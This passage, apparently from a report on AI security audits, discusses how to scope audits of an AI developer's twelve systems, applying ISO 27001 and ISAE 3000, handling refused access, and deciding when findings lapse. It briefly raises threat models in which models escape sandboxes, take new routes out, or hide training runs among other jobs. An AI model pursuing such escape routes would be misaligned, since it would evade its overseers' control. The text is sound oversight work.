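| Period | 1 January to 30 June 2026 |
| Events that reopen it | For example, payroll gains the right to create accounts, or L moves to other machines |

The exclusions need the most care. A reader can't check an entry such as "payroll: not relevant", so each entry should give evidence, as in "payroll: out, because testers with administrator rights on its servers on 14 May couldn't create an account in the sign-on system". The auditor should also decide before each test what result would put the system back in scope. Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions and the criteria for success before anyone knows the results. That way, if a tester gets from payroll into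 F (sign-on) through a forgotten account, the developer can't dismiss the account as an exception.

Published scope statements can be much less detailed. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists ten products and marks which security and privacy frameworks cover each one. A blank means "not in scope or not applicable", so a reader can't tell whether OpenAI left the product out or the framework didn't apply to it. The list has no row for a training cluster or a weight store, and it doesn't give the period that any audit covered.

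Other OpenAI pages are more precise. One notice specifies that a SOC 2 report covers OpenAI's business products and API from January to June 2025. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* claims compliance with the payment-card standard only for the parts of ChatGPT that support payments. All these pages are for customers choosing a product, but ten rows of ticks could easily give false reassurance to a reader worried about theft of the model.

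### What ISO 27001 and ISAE 3000 require

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, lets the organisation set the boundary of its scope. The rule, reproduced in High Table's *ISO 27001 Clause 4.3*, requires the organisation to consider the issues and requirements that affect it, and the "interfaces and dependencies" between its own activities and those of other organisations. It must also document the scope. A developer would therefore have to consider the owner of A (the rented training cluster), but the clause doesn't require it to list what it left out or explain why. The Cloud Security Alliance describes the scope as a concise summary, which leaves little room to list exclusions.

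*ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's standard for reports on subjects other than past financial accounts. It requires the auditor to identify the subject, the criteria and the level of assurance, and to summarise the work behind the conclusion. The description of the subject may include the period and the part of the company that the auditor examined. An auditor who reports with a symbol, such as a badge, must also make the written report readily available.

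ISO 27001 is more useful when the developer drafts the boundary, and ISAE 3000 when the auditor reports on it. Neither standard requires reasons for each excluded system or a list of events that reopen the scope. Brundage and colleagues propose that the report explain any exclusion, whether it was due to a lack of resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. An AI audit should follow this rule and also include evidence for each explanation.

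### Who should decide?

The developer knows its systems best and can draft an inventory fastest, but it has a reason to list the systems in the best condition. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers engaging outside assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This may work well for testing one model, but in an audit of the company it would let the developer choose what is audited and when.

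A negotiated scope, as in OpenAI's pilots, gives the outside evaluator a chance to point out gaps. But an evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to accept a narrower scope. The developer can also hold out longer, because the evaluator gets no access without an agreement.

An auditor who sets the scope can follow the evidence. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues appear, because narrow scopes can let companies meet commitments "in form but not in substance". But an auditor who charges by the day gains by adding systems, and one on a fixed fee gains by dropping them. The auditor also doesn't pay for the time the developer's engineers lose to the audit.

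A fixed standard removes most of the bargaining and makes reports comparable. But developers can rearrange their systems to fall just outside its definitions, and standards usually take years to update.

The best arrangement would combine these. A standard would put every system in scope by default, the developer would draft the inventory and offer evidence for exclusions, and the auditor would decide. An independent mediator could settle disputes, as Brundage and colleagues propose. The standard's writers could test whether it is clear enough by giving two auditors the same inventory and evidence and comparing their lists of systems in scope. If only one list includes L (the recommendation system), the standard needs more work.

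The auditor also needs protection against a scope that shrinks during the audit. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor may not agree to change the terms without reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. If testers got from L into the training servers in March, the developer couldn't have that finding disregarded by removing L from the scope in April.

### What happens when someone refuses access

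Suppose the owner of A won't let the auditor visit. Under ISAE 3000, this isn't yet a scope limitation, because the auditor may be able to get enough evidence another way, such as from the owner's SOC 2 report.

A scope limitation arises when the auditor can't get enough evidence. If the gap could matter to the conclusion, the auditor must give a qualified conclusion, which supports the claim "except for" the gap; disclaim a conclusion, which means giving none; or withdraw, if the law allows.

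The choice depends on how much of the claim the gap could affect. The IAASB calls an effect pervasive if it isn't confined to particular aspects of the subject, or if it could involve a substantial proportion of it. If the developer lost two weeks of approval logs from a six-month period, the auditor could conclude, with an exception for those two weeks, that staff followed the two-person rule for exporting weights. But if A's owner refuses a visit and no report covers its technicians, the auditor should disclaim a conclusion on who can copy the weights, because A has 100,000 of the 120,000 accelerators in A and B (the serving machines).

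The auditor can give a separate conclusion on each claim, so a disclaimer about theft wouldn't prevent a clean conclusion about, for instance, the filters on the public service.

None of this means the claim is false. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor gives an adverse conclusion when the evidence shows that a claim is materially and pervasively wrong, and a refusal alone doesn't show that. Brundage and colleagues go further by recommending an adverse inference, which counts an unjustified refusal against the developer. That seems fair when the developer itself refuses, but it would be unfair when a fire destroyed the records or a supplier refused access. The report should therefore state who refused and what reason they gave.

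An auditor who can see in advance that the proposed terms would lead to a disclaimer must turn down the work, unless the law requires the audit. But a developer can avoid this rule by claiming only that nobody outside the security team can copy the weights from C (the weight store). The auditor would then not need to visit A, so there would be no scope limitation and the conclusion could be clean. A technician at A could still copy the model. To prevent this, the scope statement should list every system that holds the protected asset, including those the claim leaves out.

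### How the scope goes out of date

A conclusion under ISAE 3000 about how controls worked applies only to the period the auditor examined. An auditor who later learns of a fact that would have changed the report must respond, but has no duty to run more tests. This works reasonably well for a company whose systems change slowly, but a report on an AI developer could be wrong within days.

Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding come with conditions, such as the model version, its safety settings and the way users reach it, and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the finding until somebody had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation that changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements must apply to amend its certificate. But AI developers change their systems far more often, and nobody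 has agreed on how large a change must be to count as material.

A workable test, based on the graph of who can control what, is that a change should reopen part of the audit if it creates a new path to the weights, gives a model a new way out, puts someone new in charge of a system in scope, or undermines the evidence for an exclusion from the scope.

- **New checkpoints.** Training saves these constantly, so the auditor can ignore one that goes to the usual store under the usual controls. A checkpoint that goes somewhere new needs a review. So does a model that is much better at hacking, because the sandboxes may no longer hold it.
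- **New agent permissions.** Software can check whether each one creates a new path, and the auditor can review only those that do. If staff make 50 changes a day and one in 500 creates a path, that is one review every ten days.
- **Moved workloads.** The evidence that L can't affect its neighbours applies only to the machines where testers collected it.
- **A new cloud contract.** The new owner has different technicians, buildings and audit reports. The auditor should examine these before the weights arrive.

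Serious incidents should also reopen the audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slower-changing matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. Automated monitoring can catch daily changes in a product's settings before they cause configuration drift.

A lapse rule can discourage developers from reporting changes, because a reported change may downgrade their findings. The auditor should therefore get the records of moved jobs and new permissions directly from D and F, and every finding should expire on a fixed date even if nobody reports a change. Brundage and colleagues also propose a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and recent conclusions. Without something like it, people may keep relying on an old report after its findings have lapsed.

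### A verdict for each of the twelve systems

The table assumes that the owner of A lets the auditor in, that payroll can't create accounts in F, and that L has passed the five tests of its separation from the training jobs. A full test covers every control that bears on the claims, and a limited test covers only the part named. Where earlier methods disagreed about a system, the table uses the more demanding answer. For example, G (the coding-agent platform) is two steps from the weights, which alone would justify only a limited test, but its agents use real credentials.

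| | System | Verdict | Reason | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rented training cluster | Full test, including the owner's site | Holds the weights during training | The owner refuses entry: rely on its report, or record a scope limitation |
| B | Serving machines | Full test of the developer's side; reliance on another's report for the provider's buildings and staff | Hold working copies of the model | The provider's report expires or omits these sites: test directly, or record a scope limitation |
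| C | Weight store | Full test | Holds every saved version | The developer moves the weights: the new store takes this row |
| D | Control plane | Full test | Can start, change or disguise any job | Nothing, while it can start jobs on A or B |
| E | Build and release pipeline | Full test | Can copy the weights or remove a safeguard | Another pipeline takes over releases: test that one |
| F | Sign-on and secrets store | Full test | Opens C, D and E | A separate system controls access to everything in scope: limited test of the old one |
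| G | Coding-agent platform | Full test | Runs unreleased models that can change E | Agents lose those credentials and run only released models: limited test |
| H | Evaluation sandboxes | Full test, including shared services | Run models with reduced safeguards | Only released models with no tools run there: limited test |
| I | Outside testing firm | Limited test of its test environment, credentials and logs | The rest of the firm can't reach the models | All outside tests move to H: exclude with evidence |
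| J | Customers' models and copies | Limited test of the fine-tuning service and the list of copies | Customers control the rest | A job becomes large enough to hide a training run: examine that job |
| K | Payroll | Excluded with evidence | Testers couldn't use it to reach F | It gains the right to create accounts: limited test |
| L | Recommendation system | Excluded with evidence, except its records of machine time | Passed the five tests | It fails a test or moves: limited test |

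### The recommendation system moves

Suppose the developer moves L from A to B. In the example accounts, L used 3.6 million accelerator-hours a month, a quarter of B's 14.4 million. If all the customers' work also runs on B, it takes up 11.5 million hours and leaves only 2.9 million. The developer would be 0.7 million hours short, the equivalent of about 970 accelerators running all month. It would probably have to rent more machines, possibly under a new cloud contract, which would be another reason to reopen the audit.

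Four rows change.

| | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | Full test, including the separation between L and training | Full test; the separation tests end once L's last jobs have gone and the operator has cleared its servers |
| B | Full test of the developer's side; reliance on a report for the rest | The same, plus a direct test of the separation between L and the model |
| D | Full test | Full test, with new checks of where it places L's jobs |
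| L | Excluded with evidence | Limited test until L passes the five tests on B |

The auditor can't rely on the cloud provider's report for the new test on B. That report may show that the provider separates the developer from its other customers, but L and the model now belong to the same customer. The load test also changes, because L could now slow down the filters and misuse monitors on the public service. L's work also looks more like its neighbours' on B, since both answer many short requests, so the auditor should check more of L's jobs to make sure none is a disguised model.

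The other eight verdicts stay the same unless L's engineers gain permission to install software on servers that hold the model. In that case, their accounts and laptops become part of the weights' inbound reach. The exclusion of L lapses on the day of the move, but the findings about C and H remain valid.

### Will paid auditors accept narrow scopes?

A developer that pays for its own audit can look for the auditor who asks for the least. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. Penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while refusing the business would have lost them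 customers immediately.

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects AI auditors to respond in the same way, by checking the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and cost. Customers may not object, because a company that buys an AI service wouldn't bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. People who buy a building, by contrast, usually want strict fire rules because they could lose it.

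The problem may be even worse for scope than for ratings. A rating agency that went along with a bank had to give the loans a rating they didn't deserve. An AI auditor that agrees to leave out D and F can still write a report with no false statements, so a regulator looking for wrong conclusions wouldn't find any.

Supporters of licensed verifiers want the government to set safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Scholl attributes versions of this idea to Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom, and to Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from liability, and a verifier that failed to ensure the outcomes could lose its licence. Supporters expect competition between verifiers to improve the science of measuring safety. Freedman also argues that verifiers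 could "insulate the facts" from political decisions.

The threat of losing its licence gives a verifier a real incentive, but the government may revoke the licence too late if it has to wait for a disaster to show that the verifier failed. Scholl notes that the government certified the rating agencies too. Assigning auditors at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to drive improvement.

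Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body that inspects auditors' work and can revoke their accreditation, and suggest it could have a second auditor repeat an audit. Such a body could spot a narrow scope as soon as the auditor filed the scope statement, without waiting for a disaster. Developers could still choose their main auditor, while the body picked some audits at random and assigned another firm to recheck the exclusions. If audits cost $1 million each, a recheck cost $100,000 and the body chose one audit in five, rechecks would add an average of 2% to the price of an audit.
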